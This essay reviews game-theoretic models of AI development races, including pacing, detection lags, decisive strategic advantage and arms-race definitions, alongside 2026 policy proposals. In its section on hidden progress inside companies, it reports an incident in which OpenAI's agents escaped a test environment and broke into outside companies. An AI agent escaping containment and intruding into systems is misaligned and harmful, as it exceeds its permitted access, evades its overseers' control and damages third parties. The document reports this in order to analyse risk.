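The very low research shares in the table also depend on the model's assumption that laboratories earn nothing from serving customers, who get only the computing power left over from research. The laboratories also keep the same research share throughout, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can pause or speed up at any time. A common rule that could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months would achieve less than the table suggests, leaving a 47 per cent risk even in its best version.

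### Why sharing research could slow a race

In Gan's model, laboratories slow to the same pace as under the common rule if they all publish every capability finding immediately. They then work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead. Each laboratory's research brings AI sooner for all of them and raises the danger they share, so each weighs the benefits and dangers of speed as the group would.

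This differs from the public information that Armstrong and Emery-Xu study. In their models, states or teams may know how capable a rival is but cannot use the rival's work. Learning that a rival is close can make them more reckless, because cutting safety slightly may put them ahead. If they shared every advance immediately, being level would not make them more reckless.

Real open-source releases are unlikely to work so well. Gan notes that they often come late and that laboratories keep some research private, which restores part of the incentive to race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings.

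### The White House accord of September 2026

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the President and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

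Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because a laboratory gains as much as before by finishing early. This prediction follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, since the model has no audits that could delay a release or lead a board to stop one. Gan acknowledges that the model does not measure how well the accord's oversight would work.

The accord could still reduce risk by making companies take more care. If every laboratory used 25 per cent of its computing power for safety research instead of 5, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. The laboratories would offset part of the benefit by racing harder, using all their remaining computing power for capability research. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4 per cent. Stafford and colleagues found a stronger response in their model of a race between two states,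 where some safety improvements raise the overall risk.

A voluntary promise by one laboratory to slow down would also reduce the risk much less than a common rule. If one laboratory alone adopted the common rule's research share, its two rivals would cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk would fall to 57 per cent. That is about a quarter of the reduction a binding rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down, but in Gan's model rivals may speed up if the prize is small enough relative to the laboratories' other gains.

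A laboratory could gain by secretly breaking a common rule, and an agreement among competitors to limit research could raise antitrust concerns. Writing the accord's four commitments into law would make them binding but still leave each company free to choose its speed.

### Do more firms mean more danger?

In Lee and Wilde's patent race, each firm works harder as others join. Similarly, in most of the AI models, more competitors mean more danger. But Polborn, who also co-wrote the 2026 paper on market size, finds in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes the race less reckless.

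| Model | Effect of more competitors on danger | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Armstrong and colleagues** | Usually rises | Each team is less likely to win and so to suffer from its own carelessness |
| **Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues** | Rises | The industry moves a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed |
| **Gan** | Rises in the cases calculated | Each laboratory has more rivals to take the prize from |
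| **Polborn** | Highest with two if the prize is small enough | With more players, cutting safety is less likely to change who wins |

The exception in the 2013 model occurs when capabilities are private and matter a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

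In Gan's model, the share that racing laboratories put into capability research rises from 11 per cent with two laboratories to 50 per cent with three and 95 per cent with four. The risk of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 and then 81 per cent. These figures assume that the number of laboratories does not change the total danger at a given share. If each new laboratory adds its own danger, laboratories may put less into capability research as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, up to five laboratories.

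In Polborn's model, each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but a catastrophe occurs if any player goes beyond an unknown threshold. If there is no catastrophe, Tullock's rule determines each player's chance of winning. With N equal players, the effect of a small loosening on a player's chance of winning is proportional to (N − 1)/N². That fraction is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five.

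Polborn's result differs from the 2013 model's largely because of when recklessness hurts the player responsible. In the 2013 model, a team's lack of safety causes harm only if that team wins. With five teams instead of two, each team is less likely to win, so cutting corners does it less harm on average. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player can cause a catastrophe whether or not it would have won. As players join, the expected harm to a player from loosening restrictions therefore falls much less than in the 2013 model, while the benefit keeps shrinking.

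Polborn's result also depends on the size of the prize. Under the formula, two players are worse than three only if the gain from winning is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe, both measured relative to losing the race safely. If winning is worth five times as much as avoiding a catastrophe, a third player makes the race more reckless.

In all four models, a single developer is safer than two competing ones. But the only danger the models measure is a disaster from unsafe technology, so this comparison leaves out what a sole developer of AGI might do with its power.

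## When a disaster would destroy the winner too

Unlike a firm that wins a patent race, a developer that wins an AGI race may not keep the prize, because an AI disaster could destroy the winner along with everyone else. If such a disaster is likely enough, each side has a selfish reason to hold back, as long as the other side does too.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) names Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them. Two days later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as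 a prisoner's dilemma, in which any company or country that slows down alone risks losing.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits for companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Pacing would slow progress, but not halt it, so that safety work can keep up. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Amodei has since written a second essay. Its principles for legislation include a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

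If Axios is right about which game describes the race, someone has to enforce restraint, whereas in a stag hunt each side will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too.

### How the risk changes the game

Suppose two developers get 6 each if both hold back. If both race, each gets 5, and if only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. Whenever at least one races, there is a probability d of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, so the expected payoffs from racing are multiplied by 1 − d.

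| | No risk | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 6 each | 6 each | 6 each |
| **One races alone** | 10 for the racer, 0 for the other | 8 and 0 | 5 and 0 |
| **Both race** | 5 each | 4 each | 2.5 each |

If its rival holds back, a developer gets 6 from restraint and 10(1 − d) from racing, so racing is better only when d is below 0.4. If the rival races, the developer gets 0 from restraint and 5(1 − d) from racing, so racing is better unless disaster is certain. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when d is below 0.4 and a stag hunt when d is above 0.4.

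In this example, even a high risk never makes restraint the best reply to a rival who races, because the rival has already created the danger and joining the race does not increase it.

Just above 0.4, restraint also requires almost complete trust. If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it expects 6p from restraint and 10(1 − d)p + 5(1 − d)(1 − p) from racing. Restraint is at least as good if:

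p ≥ 5(1 − d)/(1 + 5d)

| Probability of disaster | Required confidence that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 0.7 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 9% |

So far, both sides have chosen at the same time. Suppose instead that A can stop first, visibly and permanently. If d is 0.5, B then gets 6 by stopping and 5 by continuing, so it stops too. If d is 0.2, B gets 6 by stopping and 8 by continuing, so it continues. A visible, permanent stop can therefore solve the stag hunt but not the prisoner's dilemma.

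### How far firms go when they can see each other stop

Fudenberg and Koh develop this idea in *Racing to Ruin*. Two firms advance their technology at the same constant speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops can never resume. Disaster can strike as long as either firm is still advancing the frontier. Once both have stopped, the danger ends, and the firms keep earning profits from what they have built.

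A firm deciding whether to continue development compares the proportional gain in future profits with the added risk of disaster. If another month would raise all its future profits by 3 per cent and carry a 2 per cent risk of disaster, it continues. It stops when the risk equals the gain.

Fudenberg and Koh derive a floor and a ceiling for the most advanced technology the firms will reach. The floor is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. The ceiling is the point at which a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and always wrongly believed that the rival was about to stop. Such a firm goes further because it keeps expecting to gain a lead.

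The argument for the ceiling works backwards. At the ceiling, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping, because the other will see this and stop too. Both prefer that to continuing, so neither goes past the ceiling.

The argument for the floor concerns the last firm to stop, whose rival has progressed no further than it has. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress, so the last firm has at least as much reason to continue as a firm whose rival never started. The firms also cannot plan to stop together before the ceiling, because each would do better by letting the other stop and then going a little further.

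One of their examples uses Hirshleifer's difference rule to divide the market, with technology in place of effort. The table uses a hazard rate that starts at 0.2 per year and grows by about 50% each year.

| Decisiveness | When the last firm stops | Risk of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the firms always split the market evenly) | 1.0 years | 22% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 to 2.5 years | 45% to 58% |
| 1 | 1.9 to 3.5 years | 44% to 78% |

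The firms always stop eventually, but competition can more than triple the risk they accept before stopping. Solving the coordination problem therefore does not make the race safe for the public.

The argument also assumes that the danger ends when development stops. If each advance adds a permanent risk, firms weigh only the increase in that risk. Suppose the discount rate is 5 per cent, and another year of progress would raise profits by 10 per cent and the yearly hazard by two percentage points. A firm that already faces a hazard of 5 per cent a year stops development, but one that faces 35 per cent continues, because it is already unlikely to survive long enough to earn much of its future profit.

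### Slow news and three zones of trust

When a firm stops racing, its rival may take time to notice. In the meantime, the firm that stopped falls behind and still faces the danger from its rival's racing. Fudenberg and Koh study this delay in another example, with a constant hazard rate of 1 per year, which means a 63 per cent chance of disaster in one more year of racing. Even at that risk, racing forever can be an equilibrium, but only if the average delay in noticing a stop exceeds 15 years.

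With faster detection, the firms always stop eventually, though each would prefer that the other stop first. The wait is short because the firm that stops second gains only a small lead before it notices that the other has stopped, while every extra month of joint racing leaves both worse off. As detection becomes faster, the expected overshoot of the ceiling shrinks towards zero.

Doubt about the rival does more damage. Suppose each firm might be a "crazy" type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh find three zones of trust, measured by how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. If the average delay is four years, their example gives these boundaries:

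- **Low trust, below 7 per cent:** Every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- **Medium trust, 7 to 30 per cent:** Rational firms may either stop at once or race forever.
- **High trust, above 30 per cent:** A firm would stop first if it thought a rational rival was too likely to hold out, which limits the chance that two rational firms race forever.

These percentages are low because the example is so dangerous. In the high zone, if the odds that a rival is rational are double those at the zone's lower edge, two rational firms have at most a one-in-four chance of racing endlessly. At those odds, each firm can be at most 50% likely to hold out, because otherwise its rival would do better by stopping first.

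Faster detection does not always help. The next table shows payoffs, in years of current profit, for a firm that thinks its rival is about 8 per cent likely to be rational.

| Average delay before the rival notices a stop | Stop now, if a rational rival also stops now | Wait for confirmation, if a rational rival stops now | Stop first, if a rational rival waits for news | Keep racing, if a rational rival waits for news |
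|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

If a firm needs four years to confirm that its rival has stopped, waiting for confirmation is so dangerous that two rational firms can both stop early, at the same time. If confirmation takes one year, each firm would rather wait to see whether the other has stopped, and neither gains by stopping first, so both race to disaster. If it takes three months, a firm gains by stopping first because a rational rival will soon follow, so the firms again stop early, but one after the other.

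An inspection system could therefore make matters worse if it is fast enough to tempt firms to wait but too slow to reward the first to stop. This can happen at intermediate levels of trust, assuming that stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume, the threat of a renewed race might help them stop earlier, but it might also push the race past the ceiling.

### Keeping capability level with safety

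In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, so firms can slow down, pause and speed up again. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The firms face no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. If it rises above the threshold, both firms face a hazard until the threshold catches up, even if development has stopped.

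Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. One is to race at full speed whatever happens. The other is pacing, in which firms race up to the threshold and then advance with it. Each firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, the results are:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
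- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing whatever happens is not.

If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, an "effective hazard" replaces λ. This is the constant hazard that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value.

If α is 0.2, β is 0.1, safety advances at half of full speed and the discount rate is 0.15, the boundaries are 5 and 10 per cent a year.

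The lower boundary is the value of λ at which a joint race and joint pacing are worth the same. A joint race is worth 1/(0.05 + λ) years of current profit and joint pacing is worth 10, so the race is worth more when λ is below 0.05. A firm that races gets at least the value of a joint race whatever its rival does, because its own capability then sets the level of danger and a slower rival only increases its profits. No firm will therefore accept permanent pacing when λ is below 0.05.

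Both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. They would have no reason to sign an agreement to pace, even though a disaster might kill people who have no share in their profits. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the wider harm.

The upper boundary comes from the case where the leader is on the threshold and its rival is behind and always races. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, it gives up profit growth of 10 per cent a year but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the hazard is above 10 per cent, even though the rival will never slow down in return.

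Between the boundaries, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt. If its rival always races, a leader that slows down gains only a short period of safety and loses its advantage. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, slowing down lowers the leader's payoff from 0.3448 to 0.3396. Firms can still sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either speeds up. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a racing rival.

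A late start can make pacing impossible. In the example with boundaries of 5 and 10 per cent, suppose the hazard is 8 per cent a year and both firms are already above the threshold. They will pause only if safety can catch up in less than about 2.3 years. If it would take longer, each firm would lose too much growth by pausing and be exposed to danger for too long, so both keep racing.

Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, because firms give up less growth when they slow to its pace. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 2 and 4 per cent. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, models a race between two states in which some safety improvements raise the overall risk. One difference is that in the model with firms, safety research also determines how fast they can safely advance.

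However, cooperation between firms is not always safe. For some hazards in the middle range, firms that are impatient enough cannot do better than pacing, but patient firms can earn higher profits by taking turns to develop beyond the threshold, accepting some risk of disaster.

### Hidden progress inside companies

Companies usually have stronger AI systems than the ones they release. In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival sees a new capability only when a firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can then race unseen during the lag and build a lead, which remains even if its rival starts to race on finding out.

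The table continues the example with boundaries of 5 and 10 per cent.

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | If firms see each other's progress at once | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Racing only | None |
| 5.5% | Racing or pacing | 1.0 years |
| 6% | Racing or pacing | 2.1 years |
| 8% | Racing or pacing | 8.2 years |
| 12% | Pacing only | Any |

With a lag, joint racing is also an equilibrium at every level of hazard, including 12 per cent. This is a weaker kind of equilibrium, which does not require that players act sensibly after every possible deviation.

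Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to evaluators from the research organisation METR. This supports Amodei's first step, which Anthropic has committed to without waiting for its rivals. The warning in *Racing to Ruin* about faster detection does not apply here because neither firm doubts the other's rationality and each can speed up again if the other cheats.

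The extension assumes that a hidden model is harmless until its release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Axios reports. If internal models are dangerous too, a firm that races in secret faces the risk before it earns any profit, so cheating is less attractive to a firm that understands the danger. Pacing only releases would then leave the public exposed.

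### Would states agree to stop?

Two models of competition between states reach different conclusions about how far self-interest can restrain a race. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), two countries each choose between a baseline path and a faster one with less attention to risk. The first country to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country on the baseline path beats one that accelerates with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c.

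Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It therefore pays if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the left side is 2. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the cost is below 2, and in a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if it is above 2. The report's title therefore describes only one of its two cases.

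In a repeated version, AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn interim returns until it does. If c is 1 and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, a country sticks to the baseline only if it earns at least 0.11 more per round by doing so than by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must earn at least 1 more. Restraint becomes harder as AGI gets closer. The condition may be hard to meet even when AGI is far off, since a country that moves faster may also have better products to sell.

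In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and if a pausing state wins, there is none. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a catastrophe costs each state C. The chance of winning follows Hirshleifer's difference rule. The table applies their formulas to a race in which a state gets nothing if its rival wins safely, and a small advantage greatly improves the chance of winning.

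| Cost of catastrophe, C | States are level | One state has an 88% chance of winning if both choose alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

If the states are equally capable and C is 10, each pauses whatever the other does, which never happens in the RAND model. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on which state wins. A state that pauses still has an 18 per cent chance of beating a rival that races, and if it wins there is no catastrophe. Pausing therefore lowers the overall risk from 15 to about 12 per cent, which is worth the sacrifice if C is high enough. In the RAND model, one country's acceleration imposes the full cost on both, so the other gains no safety by holding back.

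A state that can still win the race is not observing a moratorium in the ordinary sense. If a pausing state could never win, a rival that raced would create the full 15 per cent risk of disaster, and racing would always be the better reply. The case for a moratorium would then depend on trust again, as in the RAND model.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite open letters, safety institutes, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and polls in which many Americans express concern. This is evidence of growing attention, but it does not establish how much harm American or Chinese leaders expect from loss of control when they decide whether to race.

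### When rivals disagree about the risk

The main objection to all these models is that rivals may disagree about the danger or not believe in it at all. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions of the danger as one of their model's limitations, and Roussel and colleagues leave the subject to future work.

In the example at the start of this section, suppose A thinks the probability of disaster is 0.5 and B thinks it is 0.2. If A holds back, B expects 8 from racing and 6 from holding back. If A races, B expects 4 from racing and 0 from holding back. B therefore races whatever A does. If A knows this, it races too, because it expects 2.5 from racing and 0 from holding back. B's lower estimate of the risk is enough to start the race, even though A thinks disaster is as likely as not.

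A may also race if it doesn't know what B believes. At a risk of 0.5, A needs to be 71 per cent confident that B will hold back before it will do the same, so a 30 per cent chance that B is a sceptic is enough to make A race. Even if neither is a sceptic, each may fear that the other is one, or that the other suspects it of being one. Fear spreads in a similar way in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

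More rivals make a race more likely. Suppose each rival is 90 per cent likely to take the danger seriously and hold back, and if even one developer races, those that hold back get nothing. A developer that fears disaster could trust a single rival enough to hold back too. With four rivals whose views are independent, the chance that all of them hold back falls to 66 per cent, and the same developer would race.

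A sceptic behaves much like the "crazy" type in *Racing to Ruin*, although it may be rational given its beliefs. Unlike that type, it might accept a binding agreement. B expects 4 from a joint race and 6 from joint restraint, so it would sign a treaty with a penalty of more than 2 for racing alone. The two sides may therefore be able to agree to enforcement even though their disagreement prevents them from relying on trust.

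This depends on the sceptic preferring joint restraint to a joint race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that believes the hazard is below the lower boundary expects to earn more if everyone races, so it would refuse to sign. Only outside pressure or evidence of a higher risk could change its decision.

Warnings from a competitor are weak evidence. If B could persuade A that the danger is high and that B will hold back, B could then race and expect 8 instead of 4. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for pacing. Karpf also questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Letting in outside evaluators is a more convincing signal than an essay, because the evaluators would make it harder for Anthropic to race in secret.

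A public accident could bring companies' estimates of the risk closer together, since each company would know that the others had seen it. Amodei urges all frontier companies to act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to them, but concedes that the incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. A company that regards it as one firm's mistake will keep its old estimate, and its rivals will have to plan for a race.

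## When winning would end the competition for good

Developers who have agreed to pace their progress can deter one another from breaking the agreement by threatening to race again, but the threat doesn't work against a developer too far ahead to catch. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals from then on. A developer with such a lead could prevent the next race, whereas the loser of a patent race can still compete for the next patent.

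*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that advocates of racing rarely use Bostrom's term, though many hold a similar idea. Amodei has written of "robust military superiority" for democracies. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will give a military advantage comparable perhaps only to that of nuclear weapons.

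### How repeated play sustains restraint

Two developers in a prisoner's dilemma may still hold back if they expect to meet repeatedly. Suppose that in each round they get 6 each if both hold back and 5 each if both race, while one that races alone gets 10 and the other gets 0. Each plans to hold back until the other races, and then to race in every later round. The discount factor δ, which lies between 0 and 1, is today's value of a payoff of 1 in the next round.

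A developer that keeps to the plan gets 6 in every round, which is worth 6/(1 − δ) today. One that cheats gets 10 now and 5 in every later round, which is worth 10 + 5δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if:

δ ≥ (10 − 6)/(10 − 5) = 0.8

If a developer discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and each round lasts a year, its δ is about 0.95, so restraint can last. If it could cheat for five years before its rival noticed, each round would in effect last five years, its δ would be about 0.78, and restraint would fail.

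Now suppose that racing alone for one round also brings a probability q of winning for good, after which the winner gets 10 in every round and the loser gets nothing. If the cheat does not win, both race from then on, as before. The condition becomes:

δ(1 − q) ≥ 0.8

| Chance of winning for good by racing alone for one round | Discount factor that restraint requires |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.89 |
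| 15% | 0.94 |
| 20% or more | None is high enough |

The chance of a final victory has the same effect as impatience, because it makes the punishment count for less. The risk of a shared disaster has the opposite effect. If half of all final victories destroyed the winner too, winning would be worth only 5 per round on average, and the required discount factor would fall back to 0.8.

Many formal race models cannot address this problem. Stafford and Trager note that static models, including the Oxford model, have no later rounds in which to punish a rival. Repeated-game models do have later rounds, but they usually start each one from the same position, whereas arms and knowledge accumulate. A developer that cheats may therefore enter the next round with a lead that makes it harder to punish.

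### How long leaders have stayed ahead

Bostrom compared the dates at which rival countries acquired six strategic technologies.

| Technology | First country | Second country | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fission bomb** | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| **Fusion bomb** | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 (a partial version in 1953) | 36 months |
| **Satellite launch** | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
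| **Human spaceflight** | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| **Deployed intercontinental missile** | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| **Missile with several independently aimed warheads** | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

Bostrom compares these lags with the length of a takeoff, the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else has started. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and perhaps none will get far enough ahead to dominate.

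A takeoff of about a year may or may not leave rivals time to catch up. In one of Bostrom's examples, a project with a six-month lead needs nine months to reach the crossover, the point after which most of the AI's improvement comes from the AI itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. It finishes in month 12, before its rival reaches the crossover in month 15.

The table supports the claim that leads of months or years are common, but not that they last. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years without gaining permanent control over the Soviet Union. Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive advantage then but been unwilling to accept the human and political consequences of using it. A commenter on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, doubted that the advantage was decisive. The commenter argued that the Soviet Union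 had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so a few atomic bombs might not have defeated it.

### Fast followers and several winners

One objection to the idea of a final victory is that the winner's ideas would leak to rivals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Toby Ord cites Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and argues that rival AI teams would stay close behind even if security were as tight as at Los Alamos. A finished AI model would also be easier to steal than a bomb factory, because a thief could copy it.

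In another reply under the same reading-group post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if AI made it 1,000 times as productive. He concluded that AI gives little reason to expect an exceptional advantage unless its capabilities jump quickly. The argument is weaker for larger projects, since one that spends 100 billion dollars would need only a hundredth of the productivity increase to reach the same size.

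Some writers think that even gradual progress could produce a decisive lead if it were fast enough. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a century of technological change compressed into a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would be comparable to the 20- to 30-year technological gap that Aschenbrenner thinks existed between the American-led coalition and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Kokotajlo (2019) similarly converts a 30-year lead in the industrial era into a lead of four months to three years.

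Kokotajlo later added a note to the copy of *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, saying that the original argument "made a big mistake". One problem with any conversion of this kind is that followers may speed up too. A rival three years behind, working ten times faster, could make those three years of progress in less than four months.

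The Industrial Revolution produced several winners. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, reports that output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890, but grew by only 7 per cent in Russia. By 1914, European states occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land. A technology that spreads slowly can therefore give some countries large and lasting advantages without leaving one country in charge of all the others.

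AI might also spread power instead of concentrating it. The Perry World House collection discusses whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. In the second case, being first might matter little, although the world could still become more dangerous.

The case that winning would end the competition for good is therefore strongest if takeoff is short, followers cannot copy the leader, and the leader is willing to use its advantage. If any of these conditions is weaker, the threat of a renewed race is more useful.

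### Fleets and first bombs

Stafford and Trager contrast two kinds of military investment. If two navies have 100 ships each, one more ship raises its owner's chance of winning from 50 to only 50.2 per cent under Tullock's rule with a decisiveness of 1. If they have one ship each, a second ship raises its owner's chance to 66.7 per cent. Diminishing returns like these help to end a race, because each addition eventually becomes worth less than it costs.

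A first atomic bomb is different because a partly finished bomb has little military use. Suppose a project needs 10 units of research and yields a prize of 100 only when it is complete. A state may have good reason to stay out of such a race, but once it has completed nine units, it has almost no reason to stop, because one more unit brings the whole prize.

This threshold makes arms control harder. States that distrust each other can cut their fleets one ship at a time, so neither risks much if the other cheats, but they can't divide the last step to a bomb that way. The threshold also undermines models in which rivals adjust their effort in small steps until one more unit brings no net gain.

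Stafford and Trager argue that AI has features of both cases but is closer to the first bomb. Current research brings immediate benefits, and its returns diminish more slowly than those from extra warheads because new technology opens new uses. Later, an AI able to improve itself might cross a threshold and gain abilities quickly. They acknowledge that returns to self-improvement could instead diminish sharply, and nobody knows how much research it would take to reach the threshold.

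Bostrom describes the possible acceleration with an equation:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into the AI, and recalcitrance is how strongly the AI resists improvement. In one example, outside effort is constant and recalcitrance is inversely proportional to the AI's capability, so capability doubles every 18 months. After the crossover, the AI's own effort adds to the researchers' effort. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 18 months.

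The next table applies this example to two projects that follow the same path one month apart. The middle column shows what would happen if capability continued to double every 18 months.

| Months since the leader's crossover | Leader's advantage with steady doubling | Leader's advantage in Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 15% |
| 17 | 4% | 104% |
| 17.9 | 4% | More than 1,000% |

A lead that hardly matters for most of the race could therefore become enormous at the end. But this result depends on assumptions about recalcitrance, and Bostrom notes that growth would slow as the system approached physical limits. The follower's one-month delay would also shrink if it could copy the leader's work. The possibility of a threshold is a reason to take seriously the idea that winning could end the competition for good, but this equation does not show that AI has such a threshold.

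### When arms pay for themselves

In Richardson's equations, the cost of a state's own arms slows its build-up. AI investments would be less of a burden if they earned the commercial returns that Zwetsloot mentions.

If two states each have a reaction of 1, a grievance of 10 and a burden of 2, their arms settle at 10 each. Lowering the burden to 1.5 raises that level to 20, and lowering it to 1.2 raises it to 50. At a burden of 1 or below, their arms never settle. By lowering the burden, commercial revenue could therefore turn a stable rivalry into an endless build-up even if neither side became more hostile.

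The revenue also makes the race harder to recognize. A company may build a larger data centre because customers will pay for it, whatever its rivals do, so growth in AI investment is poor evidence that companies are reacting to rivals in the way Richardson described. Revenue does not remove every limit, however. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled AI races", one between companies and one between superpowers, constrained only by finance and physical resources.

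### Is competition in AI an arms race?

Scharre argues that military competition in AI is real but is not an arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile. Its largest effects on national power may come from civilian uses that raise productivity. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* adds that the leading companies are driven by profit and are not building weapons.

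Scharre's main test comes from Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rivals, caused by their competition. Spending normally grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year, and by more than 10 per cent in an arms race. Scharre cites an estimate that the US Department of Defense spent 5 billion dollars on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent and said the United States and China were competing over adoption.

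These figures are good evidence that AI had not caused a general surge in military spending, but weaker evidence about competition in AI itself, because Wallace's test concerns growth in the whole budget. If spending on AI started at 5 billion dollars in a budget of 700 billion, it could double every year for four years and still add less than 10 per cent a year to the total. Counting only military projects also leaves out civilian systems that a government could later use militarily. Scharre replies that including private spending would make the word "arms" even less suitable, since most of that spending does not go to weapons.

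Hatz finds that scholars tend to agree with Scharre about AI competition as a whole, and many prefer the term "technology race", though they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military applications. The term matters less for the formal models, because a patent race requires only a reward for being first, and a security dilemma requires only precautions that make another state less safe. Scharre thinks military AI is better described as a security dilemma than as an arms race.

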